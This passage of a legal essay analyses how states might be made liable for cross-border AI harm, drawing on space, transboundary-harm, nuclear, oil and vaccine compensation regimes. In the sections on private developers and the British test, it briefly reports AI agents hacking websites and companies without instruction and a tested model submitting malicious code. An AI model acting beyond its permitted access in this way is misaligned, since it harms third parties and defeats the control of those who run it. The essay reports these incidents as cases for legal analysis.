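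Article XII requires compensation to restore the victim to the condition "which would have existed if the damage had not occurred". Canada spent about C$13.97 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6,041,174.70. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada counted only its extra spending, leaving out staff and equipment that it would have paid for anyway. It also left out interest and the roughly $3 million that the United States spent helping.

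If negotiations do not settle a claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member claims commission. Each side appoints one member, and the two governments choose the chair together. A state cannot block the process by refusing to take part, because the UN Secretary-General can appoint the chair, who can then sit alone. The weak point is that, under Article XIX, the commission's award binds the parties only if they have agreed that it will. Otherwise it is a published recommendation, which they must consider in good faith.

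Canada and the Soviet Union settled without setting up a commission. After three rounds of talks in 1980, they signed a protocol on 2 April 1981 under which the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, half of what Canada had claimed and a little over a fifth of what it had spent.

The protocol's three short articles make the payment a "full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite, and do not mention damage, liability or the convention. Von der Dunk (2010), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind*, therefore calls the payment *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary and without admission of a legal duty. Schwartz and Berlin still regard the settlement as an important precedent. The settlement left open whether cleaning up counts as damage. The UN General Assembly addressed this only in 1992, in non-binding principles under which launching states should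 reimburse search and clean-up costs.

Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for all activities with "a high degree of risk". If that were right, victims of a dangerous AI system might not need a new treaty. But the protocol does not address this argument, and Pedrazzi finds it difficult to tell how far the convention has become customary law even for space. A claimant today could cite Canada's argument, but no ruling has accepted it.

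### Private launches

States also have to answer for private companies in space. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, on which the Liability Convention builds, makes each state responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The state must also authorise and continuously supervise what its companies do there. On the prevailing interpretation, this is a large exception to the ordinary rules of attribution, under which a private company's conduct is usually not the state's own. Pedrazzi traces it to a compromise between the United States, which wanted companies to be free to use space, and the Soviet Union, which wanted to ban them from it. They agreed to allow private activity if a government took responsibility for it.

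The Liability Convention covers most private launches, though it does not mention them, because a state counts as a launching state when a rocket launches from its territory. Scientific American gives the example of SpaceX, whose launches expose the US government to claims for damage abroad.

Governments can pass some of that cost on to launch companies. *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy* (Worthy, 2025) describes the American scheme. A company that wants a launch licence must have insurance or assets to cover the largest loss it is likely to cause to others, up to a cap of $500 million. The government covers claims above the insured amount, up to roughly $3 billion. The foreign victim's government does not have to deal with this scheme.

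### The 2009 collision

Absolute liability does not apply when one state's space object damages another's in orbit. Article III of the Liability Convention requires compensation in that case only if there was fault. The first collision between two intact satellites happened on 10 February 2009, about 785 kilometres above Siberia. Iridium 33, a working communications satellite owned by an American company, collided with Cosmos 2251, a Russian military satellite that had been out of control since 1995.

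The convention does not define fault. Von der Dunk tries a dictionary definition, under which a party is at fault if it had a choice and chose badly. Russia had no choice, since nobody could steer its dead satellite, but Iridium could have moved its satellite if someone had warned it. The definition therefore points to Iridium rather than Russia, even though Iridium's satellite was working and in its proper orbit. Von der Dunk calls this counter-intuitive. It is also unclear what Iridium could have known, because public Pentagon data predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with a margin of error of several kilometres.

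According to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*, Russia pointed out that Iridium had failed to move its satellite and that no international rule required Russia to dispose of a dead one. Iridium replied that it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming. Tracking data for that part of orbit was limited, and neither side had enough evidence to prove fault.

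Identifying the launching states was also a problem. Iridium had bought its launch from the Russian Space Agency, on a Russian rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so Russia was a launching state of the American satellite as well as its own. It is doubtful that the United States was one, because the definition does not mention the nationality of the company that buys the launch. Von der Dunk thinks the convention probably did not apply at all. LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability* notes that no state has pursued a claim.

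Canada received C$3 million after a satellite crash that injured nobody, while no claim followed the loss of a working Iridium satellite. Money and politics partly explain the difference; Iridium, for example, had a spare satellite ready. But proving fault would also have required evidence of who knew what and when, and the victims of a military AI error would need the same kind of evidence.

### The house in Florida

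On 8 March 2024 a 0.7-kilogram piece of metal fell through the roof of Alejandro Otero's house in Naples, Florida, while his son was in the next room. The metal came from a 2.6-tonne pallet of old batteries that controllers had released from the International Space Station three years earlier. NASA had said the pallet would burn up harmlessly.

If the metal had fallen on a house in Mexico, the Mexican government could have claimed the cost of the damage without proving that NASA was careless. Otero's family could not, because the convention excludes nationals of the launching state and in any case gives private people no right to claim. Worthy, the family's lawyer, argued that Americans deserved the same protection as foreigners and that NASA should pay without proof of fault. She also had to argue negligence, because the American statute on suing the federal government requires it. NASA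 settled for $44,151.22, including $14,151.22 for the family's insurer, and admitted no liability.

Another state, Japan, might have been liable. Napier and Doyle (2025) point out in *The law as a last line of defence* that Japan had registered the pallet, which probably makes it a launching state. The United States could in theory have asked Japan for the money, but the Oteros could not have forced the United States government to do so.

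An AI treaty that copied Article VII would exclude most people harmed by a government's AI in peacetime. Someone misidentified by police software, or whose benefits are stopped by an algorithm, usually lives in the country that runs the system. The convention leaves people in that position to their own courts, and the space treaties do not require those courts to apply the convention's standard.

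### AI on board spacecraft

The convention already covers some AI systems. If software steers a satellite into the wrong descent and the wreckage kills someone in another country, the launching state must pay. Article II depends only on whether the space object caused the damage, so it does not matter whether the error came from a person, a sensor or a neural network, or whether the software runs on board or at a ground station.

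Software matters a great deal in orbit, where liability depends on fault. *Space AI* (2025), a survey of the technology, notes that international law does not clarify how to judge fault when a model error causes an accident. If satellites from two countries collide because one made an unexpected automatic manoeuvre, lawyers would have to decide whether the fault lies in the manoeuvre or in the decision to trust the software, or whether there was no fault at all.

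The convention less clearly covers harm from systems that only use data from space, because no space object strikes anyone. Pedrazzi says that the causal link must be sufficiently direct, and it is an open question whether damage without physical impact counts, such as damage from a satellite's radio signals. The convention does not apply to the Tomahawk that hit the Minab school, because a cruise missile stays in the atmosphere.

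### Would the same reasons hold for other AI?

Pedrazzi argues that absolute liability rests on the position of the victims, who are "innocent" because they take no part in the launch and cannot avoid the debris. The rule also spreads the cost of an activity that states considered useful but dangerous. It was practical because few states could launch anything, an observer could usually work out whose object had fallen, and accidents on the ground were very rare. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 cases in which one country's space debris had turned up in another, with a Cuban cow as the only casualty.

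Promising to pay therefore cost little. When the American space station Skylab was about to fall that year, NASA's general counsel said claimants would only have to show that Skylab had caused the damage. The debris came down in the Australian desert, and Australia did not claim compensation.

AI has far more builders and users than spaceflight had in 1972. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot by adapting an open American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company is the obvious defendant, but the American developer's liability is unsettled. This is a serious obstacle to a general treaty on AI harm, but a much smaller one to a treaty that covers only AI that states use. Under the Liability Convention it makes no difference who built the satellite's engine. A similar rule for AI would spare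 the Minab families from having to divide blame between Central Command and Palantir.

Copying is a smaller problem than it may seem, for the same reason. Thousands of copies of a model may be running at once, but a particular copy does the harm, and somebody is running that copy. In the British test, the AI Security Institute was running it. Stolen copies are a harder case, because a state that loses control of its satellite still pays for the damage the satellite does, but few states would agree to pay for everything a thief does with a stolen model.

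The biggest difference between space objects and AI systems is in tracing the cause of harm. Under the Registration Convention of the 1970s, launching states must enter their objects in a national register and inform the UN. No equivalent register exists for AI systems, and armed forces would resist publishing one. In war, a weapon may leave evidence, as the Tomahawk did at Minab, but a missile fragment does not show whether software recommended the target. Canada did not have to prove anything about the inside of Cosmos 954, but if victims had to prove that an AI system was involved, they would need the attacker's internal records, and the attacker would have a reason to deny using AI.

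The pupils at Minab were just as innocent, with no more control over Maven than Canadian trappers had over a Soviet reactor. War complicates the rest of the comparison, because an army means to destroy its targets and the law allows it to cause some incidental civilian deaths, whereas nobody launches a satellite to hit something. A treaty would have to separate accidental deaths from those that attackers expected and the law permitted. The enemy may also have tried to fool the software, for example with decoys. Article VI would deal with some of this, because gross negligence or deliberate conduct by the claimant state reduces what it can recover. The attacker might cite Iran's decision to leave a school inside a naval compound, but would have to prove that the decision was grossly negligent and contributed to the deaths.

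The convention's procedure would also work poorly between hostile states. The United States and Iran have no diplomatic relations. Article IX would let Iran send its claim through another state or the UN, but a commission's award would bind the United States only if it had agreed to that in advance.

Rarity is the reason that most clearly does not carry over to AI. The hypothetical bombing campaign hit about 13 wrong targets in a month, while the convention has produced one claim since 1972. States would therefore expect an AI treaty to cost them much more, and might refuse to sign one. But the higher cost is not a reason why they should not pay. If anything, frequent accidents make uncompensated losses a larger problem.

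Much of the harm AI causes is also not physical. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. Article I does not cover damage to reputation, and it probably does not cover lost time. A wrongly stopped benefit payment might count as a loss of property, but the drafters chiefly had physical damage in mind. The space model suits deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings, but it would need a new definition of damage to cover anything else.

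Schwartz and Berlin, discussing an old American case about pollution that crossed a state border, write that a reasonableness test works within a community that shares a standard of the public good. Sovereign states do not share one, so a state cannot expect its neighbour to bear losses for a benefit the neighbour may not value. This argument for strict liability between states applies with little change to targeting software, since Iran has no reason to accept an American judgment that a certain error rate is reasonable.

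### What a "deploying state" would be

An AI treaty modelled on the convention would need its own version of the launching state. The natural candidate is the deploying state, meaning a state whose officials use the system or which pays a contractor to run it. That would be the United States at Minab and the United Kingdom in the test. States that ran a system together would each owe the full sum and could divide it among themselves, as they do for joint launches. The supplier would owe the victims nothing under the treaty, much as the nuclear conventions channel claims to a plant's operator. The state could still seek a contribution from the supplier by contract.

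A space launch is a single public event, whereas a government can switch on an AI system in secret and change it with an update. Liability for AI would therefore have to attach to the use that caused the harm. So that claimants do not have to trace the harm to an AI system, they could be required to prove only that the state's missile, vehicle or agency did the damage. The state would then pay unless it showed that no AI system had recommended, selected or carried out the act.

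The hardest part of Article I to copy is the territorial rule. A state is a launching state if the rocket leaves from its soil, even if it had no other role in the mission. By analogy, a state would be liable for every private AI service that runs in its data centres, making the United States liable for much of the world's commercial AI. States accepted this rule for space together with a duty to authorise and supervise their companies' activities there, but no government supervises private AI that closely. A treaty could drop the rule, or apply it only to systems that the host state has licensed. Without the rule, the host state would owe compensation for private systems only if it had failed in its duty of due diligence.

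## Cross-border harm in peacetime: the duty of care and operator liability

A state that hosts a private AI developer ordinarily owes no compensation for harm the developer accidentally causes abroad, unless the state was careless in preventing it. International law requires states to make reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm to one another. For a few dangerous activities, such as nuclear power and shipping oil, governments have gone further and made operators liable without proof of fault, with other funds available if the operator's payment falls short.

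### The duty to prevent harm abroad

The founding case concerned a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but the United States took the matter up with Canada. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. The tribunal did not examine how careful Canada had been, because Canada had agreed in 1935 to pay for whatever damage the tribunal found. It also provided for payment without fault. If fumes caused harm while the smelter was obeying the tribunal's emission rules, an indemnity would still be due once the two governments had arranged for it.

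Later cases focused on the state's own conduct. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court said a state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of others. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about a mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and negotiate as a treaty required, but that Argentina had not proved that Uruguay failed to take due care to prevent pollution. It declared the procedural breach but awarded Argentina no money.

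The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) turned the case law into 19 articles, separate from the articles on state responsibility it adopted the same year. Article 3 requires a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. Under the commentary, states do not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. They must take the care expected of "a good Government", and the care required increases with the danger and changes with technology. States do not bear the risk of consequences that nobody could have foreseen.

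The articles on preventing transboundary harm are not binding in themselves. The UN General Assembly took note of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the UN web page *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them. But the International Court of Justice treats the underlying duty to protect other states' environment as customary law. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the Court described this as a duty of conduct, not of result. Due diligence includes taking precautions that reflect current science, assessing risks, and notifying and consulting other states.

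The Court called the standard for climate harm "stringent" because the science is settled and every state is exposed. The same argument could apply to the most dangerous AI systems, but the evidence on how likely they are to cause a catastrophe is far less settled than that on greenhouse gases.

In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent chemicals into the Rhine, and the Swiss government acknowledged that it had regulated its pharmaceutical industry with too little care. If it had regulated the industry carefully, it would have owed its neighbours nothing, even if the chemicals had still reached the river.

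### Hosting private AI developers

AI developers have already had cross-border accidents. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026) lists several from that year. In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. In July, OpenAI agents compromised Hugging Face, a company that develops computational tools, and in late September it emerged that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to. Anthropic has acknowledged that an early version of Claude hacked three companies during training, and it reported a further incident in September.

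None of this is state conduct under the rules of attribution. If the agents that hacked the Australian site were running in the United States, Australia could claim against the United States only for failing to regulate OpenAI properly.

Under the 2001 articles, a host state must set up a regulatory framework for private operators and apply it, but it does not have to run or inspect every model itself. Article 6 requires prior authorisation for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, and again for a major change to it, such as the large-scale use of new technology. Article 7 requires an assessment of the possible harm in other countries before the state gives permission. If an operator breaks the terms, the state has to act, and may have to withdraw the authorisation. Applied to AI, this would mean licences for developers whose systems can do serious damage abroad, fresh approval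 for much more capable models, and risk assessments that include harm to people in other countries. A state that licenses no AI developers would have difficulty showing that it had met these requirements.

Risk under the articles is objective, so an activity can be risky even if those running it underestimated the danger, provided that a properly informed observer would have seen it. An activity that seemed safe at the start can come within the articles later as knowledge improves. After the incidents of 2026, a host state could hardly argue that nobody foresaw an agent leaving its test environment and breaking into someone else's computers.

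A state also could not defend itself by pointing out that it regulates AI just as lightly at home. Britain tried a similar defence in the nineteenth century, after private British shipyards had built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which attacked Union merchant ships. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators thought this too narrow, because a state must amend its laws if they are insufficient. In 1872 they awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. A state can therefore owe large sums for harm involving private companies, but only if it failed to exercise due diligence.

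Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay where the harm could be irreversible. On their strong reading of the principle, developers must show that a system is safe before selling it. They take this reasoning from a 1995 dissent by ICJ Judge Weeramantry, who would have placed the burden of proof on the party creating the danger because that party usually holds the information.

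Their other foundation is the right to life. Its ban on arbitrary killing applies only to agents of the state, but states also have a duty to protect life, which can require them to control private companies. Human rights law already has courts and monitoring bodies that can hear complaints, whereas a claimant who relied on the precautionary principle alone might struggle to find a tribunal with jurisdiction.

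Critics object that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to avoid speculative dangers. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar whom these critics often cite, accepts precaution where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. A more serious legal difficulty is that precaution can be read more weakly, as permitting states to restrict a technology without requiring them to do so. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this reading, and the trade and European Union rulings they discuss mostly support it, since governments in those cases were defending restrictions they had already imposed.

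Even if they are right about the duty to regulate, a state would owe compensation under that duty only if it failed to regulate. A state that required proof of safety and checked it competently would have met the duty, even if a model still caused damage abroad. For ordinary accidents, their argument matters mainly because it weakens a host state's defence that it did not act because the science of AI risk was unsettled.

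### Harm without physical consequences

The 2001 articles cover activities that may cause significant harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude harm that one country's monetary or economic policy does to another. Its commentary goes further and requires the harm to flow from a physical quality of the activity itself. For a stockpile of weapons, for example, it counts the danger of an explosion in storage but not the danger that someone will fire the weapons in a war.

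The articles clearly cover a delivery drone that strays over a border because of a software error and hits a house. It is less clear whether they cover an AI agent that breaks into the controls of a foreign dam and floods a village. The flood is physical, but it does not result from any physical quality of the computer running the agent, so the wording of the commentary might exclude it. That would be odd, since a hacking accident is nothing like a monetary policy, and a tribunal could reasonably give more weight to the purpose of the limit than to the example.

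Deleted data and emptied bank accounts are almost certainly excluded, because the rules cover only harm with physical consequences. If changing the physical state of a disk by deleting a file counted, so would almost everything people do with computers, and the limit would mean nothing. Financial loss does count when it follows from physical damage. In its later work on compensation, the International Law Commission included an injured person's lost earnings, and noted that some treaties now provide compensation for income lost when pollution spoils the environment a business depends on. A clinic forced to close could therefore recover its lost income if a drone had wrecked its roof, but probably not if an AI agent had erased its records.

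The drafters also narrowed the articles by leaving out a clause that had been in square brackets in a working-group draft, now in the United Nations archives. The clause covered activities that carried no such risk but still caused significant harm. It would have covered a model whose dangerous behaviour nobody foresaw.

Victims of data loss can still turn to customary law, because the *Corfu Channel* principle protects the rights of other states and is not limited to physical harm. States disagree about whether it applies to computer networks. The Netherlands is among those that accept a duty of due diligence in cyberspace, but Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established one. The climate opinion does not settle the dispute, because it extends the duty only within environmental law.

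### The operator pays without fault

The Commission always knew that careful states would leave some victims without a remedy. In 2006 it adopted a companion text, which the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006) reproduces, for damage that happens although the state has met its duty of prevention. Principle 4 sets out where the money should come from:

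1. The operator, or another suitable party, is liable without proof of fault.
2. The operator has to hold insurance, bonds or another financial guarantee.
3. Where appropriate, the industry has to set up a common fund.
4. If all this is not enough, the state ensures that more money is available.

The operator is whoever was in command or control of the activity at the time of the incident. If an agent escapes during training, that would be the developer. Tran imagines a medical chatbot that a Southeast Asian company builds on an American model. The operator there would probably be the local company, which may have little money, so the insurance requirement matters as much as the liability.

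The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) defends liability without fault on two grounds. Whoever creates a danger for profit should bear the losses it causes, and victims cannot fairly be expected to prove negligence in a complex technology whose workings the industry keeps secret. Both reasons apply to developers of advanced AI. The commentary also concedes that fault may be the better test for activities that are not dangerous in themselves but could still do significant harm, which probably describes most commercial chatbots. A regime for AI would have to distinguish between these kinds of activity, and liability without fault is easier to justify for an agent with access to hacking tools than for a customer-service assistant.

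Victims would still have to prove that the activity caused their loss. "Adequate" compensation can be less than full, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly out of proportion to the damage. Treaties of this kind usually exempt the operator if the damage resulted from war, an extraordinary natural event, an order by the authorities of the injured state, or a third party's deliberate wrongdoing. The war exemption would exclude a case like the school in Minab. The third-party exemption might protect a developer if a thief stole and misused its model, but it would not cover harm caused by the developer's own agent, because the law does not treat a model as a person separate from the company that runs it.

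The Commission explained that a state need not itself pay compensation under the 2006 principles, and observed that states had accepted direct liability essentially only for space objects. The principles are also non-binding. The Commission thought states were more likely to accept them in that form, and it deliberately left open how far customary law already required the same thing. A government could therefore adopt the 2006 text as a model for AI, but a victim cannot sue on it.

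### Nuclear power

Governments have developed operator liability most fully for nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a plant is liable for an accident, and victims do not have to prove fault. Placing all liability on the operator is called channelling. If a faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims claim from the operator and cannot sue the valve's manufacturer. The operator can generally recover from the manufacturer only if their contract says so. The operator must carry insurance, its liability may be capped, and claims usually go to the courts of the country where the accident happened.

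European states that have joined the most recent version of the Paris system have three layers of compensation. The operator must cover at least €700 million. The state where the plant stands provides public funds to bring the total to €1.2 billion, and all the member states together contribute a further €300 million.

The United States stayed outside these two conventions and relied on its Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Insurers at the time would offer only about $60 million of cover per plant, and manufacturers would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress therefore promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the insurance, and capped everyone's liability at the total. It has since replaced most of the public money with the industry's own:

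- Each large power plant must buy $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country, including those that had nothing to do with it, owes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. That makes a pool of roughly $16 billion.
- Beyond the pool, nobody has a fixed duty to pay. The Act commits Congress to consider what else is needed, which could mean public money or new charges on the industry.

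Under the Act, victims can in principle sue a supplier, but the plant's cover pays the damages, whoever the court finds liable. Liability is not always strict, because claims rest on the law of the individual states. If the regulator declares a serious accident "extraordinary", however, operators have to give up most of their defences, including the argument that they were not negligent. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million, and no accident has yet drawn on the industry's pool.

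The Department of Energy uses public money to indemnify the contractors that run its nuclear sites, including weapons laboratories, up to a similar ceiling. For AI that a government commissions from a company, this is a closer precedent than the rules for power stations, because the activity is the government's own and the contractor does not have to insure against a catastrophe on the government's behalf.

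The international conventions on nuclear liability are less helpful for military AI. They exempt the operator from liability for accidents caused by armed conflict, and the revised Vienna Convention does not cover installations used for non-peaceful purposes. They do cover states that operate civilian nuclear plants. Under the Vienna Convention, such a state cannot plead immunity when victims sue it in the competent court, but its property remains immune from seizure to enforce a judgment.

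### Chernobyl

In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. It was the worst nuclear accident in history, but no state brought a claim against another. The Soviet Union had not joined the Paris or Vienna conventions, so only the general duty of due diligence could support a claim. There was considerable evidence of carelessness in the reactor's design and in how its operators ran the final test. West Germany and Britain nevertheless compensated their own farmers and did not pursue the Soviet government, which maintained that the precautions taken abroad had been excessive.

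Seven years before Chernobyl, Canada had claimed compensation for the debris of the satellite Cosmos 954, which had injured nobody, under a treaty that made fault irrelevant. The treaty was probably not the only reason that Canada claimed and the states affected by Chernobyl did not. States with their own reactors had reason to avoid a precedent that might be used against them, and the sums after Chernobyl could have been enormous. Governments with large AI industries would have the same reason not to claim. If compensation depends on one government accusing another of carelessness, victims may get nothing even where the accusation would be justified.

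### Oil spills and vaccines

The oil pollution treaties avoid such accusations almost entirely. After the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, maritime states made the registered owner of a tanker liable for spills without proof of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. The owner must insure against this liability. Above the limit, an international fund pays, financed by companies that receive large quantities of oil by sea. Victims apply to the fund directly, and their governments do not have to prove anything against the country whose flag the ship flew.

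The limits have sometimes been far too low. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, expected claims so exceeded the money available that the fund at first paid only 15 per cent of each loss. The combined limit for the shipowner and the fund rose in 2003 to 203 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $280 million. For states that join a supplementary fund, the limit is 750 million special drawing rights. Claims outside such schemes can take much longer to resolve. Those over the *Amoco Cadiz*, which broke up off Brittany in 1978, took 13 years in an American court.

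A fund of this kind could work for commercial AI, with a levy on the companies that sell or use the most computing power. It would have to be changed to cover governments, because the oil fund does not pay for spills from warships or from state vessels on non-commercial service. These schemes have repeatedly left out states' own activities.

The Covax vaccine scheme shows how a compensation fund can work across countries with very different courts. Covax supplied Covid-19 vaccines to poorer countries, but manufacturers would not deliver without protection from lawsuits, so from 2021 a no-fault programme offered compensation to people in 92 lower-income economies who suffered a serious injury from a dose. Claimants had to show that the vaccine had probably caused the injury, but not that anyone had made a mistake. The payment was a lump sum based on the country's income per head and the severity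 of the harm, and anyone who accepted it gave up the right to sue.

A levy on each dose, initially ten US cents, paid for the programme. Donors had bought the doses, so the cost fell mainly on them rather than the manufacturers. That was defensible in a pandemic, when the aim was to get vaccines to people quickly. Linking payments to national income is harder to defend for AI accidents, because the same injury from the same system would bring many times more compensation in Norway than in Malawi.

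### The state as insurer of last resort

Tran compares vaccine, nuclear, financial and environmental compensation schemes to find which parts might suit cross-border AI harm. She sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly they require a response. Private insurers can handle simple harms with identifiable victims, and some are already piloting cover for losses from chatbot errors. For a nuclear accident, the state has to back the insurers. Sudden and complex crises, such as a financial crash or an AI system that misreads a military warning, require governments to act together, often when their interests conflict. Slow and diffuse harms are the hardest to compensate.

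The comparison supports strict liability, channelling and shared funds, but Tran doubts that rival states will agree on them while racing to build AI. She also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private technology that, unlike vaccines, does not clearly provide a public good.

Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI insurance, has proposed two arrangements modelled partly on those for nuclear power. For large accidents that insurers can still cover, developers of the most advanced models would bear strict, exclusive and limited liability and would have to carry insurance. For risks that no insurer can cover, including human extinction, the state would indemnify developers and charge them a compulsory fee proportional to the risk.

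The fee matters most, since nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. The government would set it by surveying experts, including the developers, and scoring their answers with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. This method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents collectively predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy. The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more public money to projects with many contributors.

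A developer could lower its fee by reducing the risks the experts were worried about, so the scheme would give it a reason to be careful long before any accident. The survey is the weak point, because experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe and the few companies with the best information would also be paying the fees. The scoring method also assumes that respondents do not coordinate their answers, which is doubtful for a few firms whose staff know one another.

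Critics have long complained that public guarantees of this sort let companies keep the profits while the public takes the losses. The size of the nuclear subsidy has been disputed for decades. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year for each reactor. A later correction of their method cut this to roughly a tenth, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The Commission warned in its 2006 commentary that a liability cap set too low can become a licence to injure others.

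The complaint that state backing makes the public take over private losses is a good reason to reject a free guarantee with a low cap. It is much less persuasive against a scheme in which the company's insurance pays first, the rest of the industry pays next, and the state charges for whatever it covers after that. Making competitors share the cost also gives each of them an interest in the others' safety. The state can pay victims quickly and recover the money afterwards, as the American Superfund programme does when it cleans up a contaminated site and then pursues the polluter. If a government runs the system itself, there is no private operator whose losses the public would take over, and the remaining question is whether the government has given its supplier too generous an indemnity.

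### The British test, had it caused loss abroad

In the AI Security Institute's test, the maintainer of the software project refused the malicious code. Suppose the maintainer had accepted it, and a public hospital in the Netherlands had installed the update, lost a month of patient records and spent €5 million recovering them.

The institute is part of a British ministry, so its conduct is the state's own, and the Dutch government would not need to show that Britain had failed to regulate a private company. It would still need to identify a rule that Britain had broken. The 2001 articles probably would not help, because the hospital lost data and money but suffered no physical damage. That leaves the customary duty of due diligence, which the Netherlands accepts for cyberspace but Britain does not regard as established there.

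The Dutch could also argue that Britain had violated their sovereignty by interfering with a public service. Britain has said since 2018 that it does not recognise a specific rule against violating sovereignty through cyber operations. EJIL: Talk! raises the question of whether the rule requires intent for states that do recognise it, which matters a great deal when an AI model intrudes without being told to.

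If a tribunal did apply a duty of due diligence, I think Britain would probably lose on the reported facts. The institute had left internet access open, switched off the misuse filters and, by its own account, been too slow to reconsider the arrangement as models improved. Its quick response would count in Britain's favour, but containing the incident within an hour would not excuse careless preparation. But if the institute had cut off the internet and the model had escaped through a flaw no competent engineer knew about, Britain would have met its duty and the hospital would bear the €5 million.

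Under the 2006 principles the precautions would not matter. The institute commanded the activity, so it would be the operator, a role the commentary expressly allows a state to hold. Anthropic would owe the hospital nothing, although the institute might recover part of the cost from the company if their contract allowed it. Like the 2001 articles, however, the principles are limited to physical consequences, so an AI agreement would have to define damage to include lost data and the cost of restoring it.

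Britain has accepted liability of this kind for one dangerous government activity. In 1989 heavy rain washed plutonium from the Atomic Weapons Establishment at Aldermaston onto land belonging to the company Blue Circle, and a sale of the estate fell through. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 the company did not have to prove negligence, and the Ministry of Defence had to pay about £5 million. The International Law Commission contrasts this case with that of the Merlins, a family whose house near the Sellafield nuclear site contained radioactive dust. They recovered nothing for the house's fall in value, because the court held that it had not been physically damaged. The Dutch hospital would be in much the same position as the Merlins unless the law counted corrupted records as damaged property.

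Governments have also paid foreigners for test accidents without accepting a legal duty to pay. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with more than twice the expected force, and the fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the crew died that year. The United States paid Japan $2 million and said the payment did not concern legal liability. Britain might well pay the hospital on similar terms, if only to protect the institute's reputation and its own relations with a close ally. If Britain refused, and the Dutch government did not want a quarrel, the hospital would have to sue in an English court.

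## Suing a government in its own courts

People hurt by a state's AI system usually have to sue that state in its own courts, because international law generally gives states immunity in other countries' courts. The Dutch hospital would therefore have to sue in an English court. Britain's Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government much as they would sue a private employer, so the hospital would still have to prove that the institute was careless. The United States and Germany also generally require proof of fault. French courts have for more than a century made the state pay for some accidents that were nobody's fault. In all three countries, though, a claim that arises from combat will very probably fail.

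### The American rule against strict liability

Nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented. The consent must be express, and courts read it narrowly, as Just Security's *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death* explains. For accidents, the usual consent is the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. With listed exceptions, it covers injuries caused by the "negligent or wrongful act or omission" of a government employee, if a private person would be liable under local law.

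The Act's exceptions do not include strict liability, so for some years it was arguable that the Act allowed it. The question reached the courts after military jets on a training flight broke the sound barrier over North Carolina and a homeowner named Nelms sued for $16,000, blaming them for damage to his house. According to the Fourth Circuit's opinion in *Nelms v. Laird*, the Air Force admitted causing a sonic boom near the house but denied that it had done the damage. Nelms could not show that anyone had planned or flown the mission carelessly, but the appeals court let him continue because North Carolina law makes people who cause sonic booms liable without fault.

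The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two in *Laird v. Nelms* (1972). Justice Rehnquist wrote that the words "negligent or wrongful" set a single federal limit, whatever state law provides. He relied on a 1953 ruling in which the Court had also refused strict liability, after two cargo ships exploded in the harbour of Texas City. That was a test case for some 300 claims worth $200 million. Congress then compensated the victims through a special law but did not amend the Act, which Rehnquist took as a sign that it accepted the ruling.

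Justice Stewart, dissenting, pointed out that a House committee deliberately widened the draft in 1942 from "negligence" to "negligent or wrongful" to cover wrongful acts that were not careless. He thought Congress had listed all the exceptions it wanted. His reading fits the text at least as well as Rehnquist's, since a private person in North Carolina would have had to pay. But the majority's rule stands. If a state made everyone who runs autonomous agents strictly liable for the damage those agents do, a private laboratory would have to pay for damage caused despite reasonable care, while a federal one would not.

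### Where an AI claim would stop

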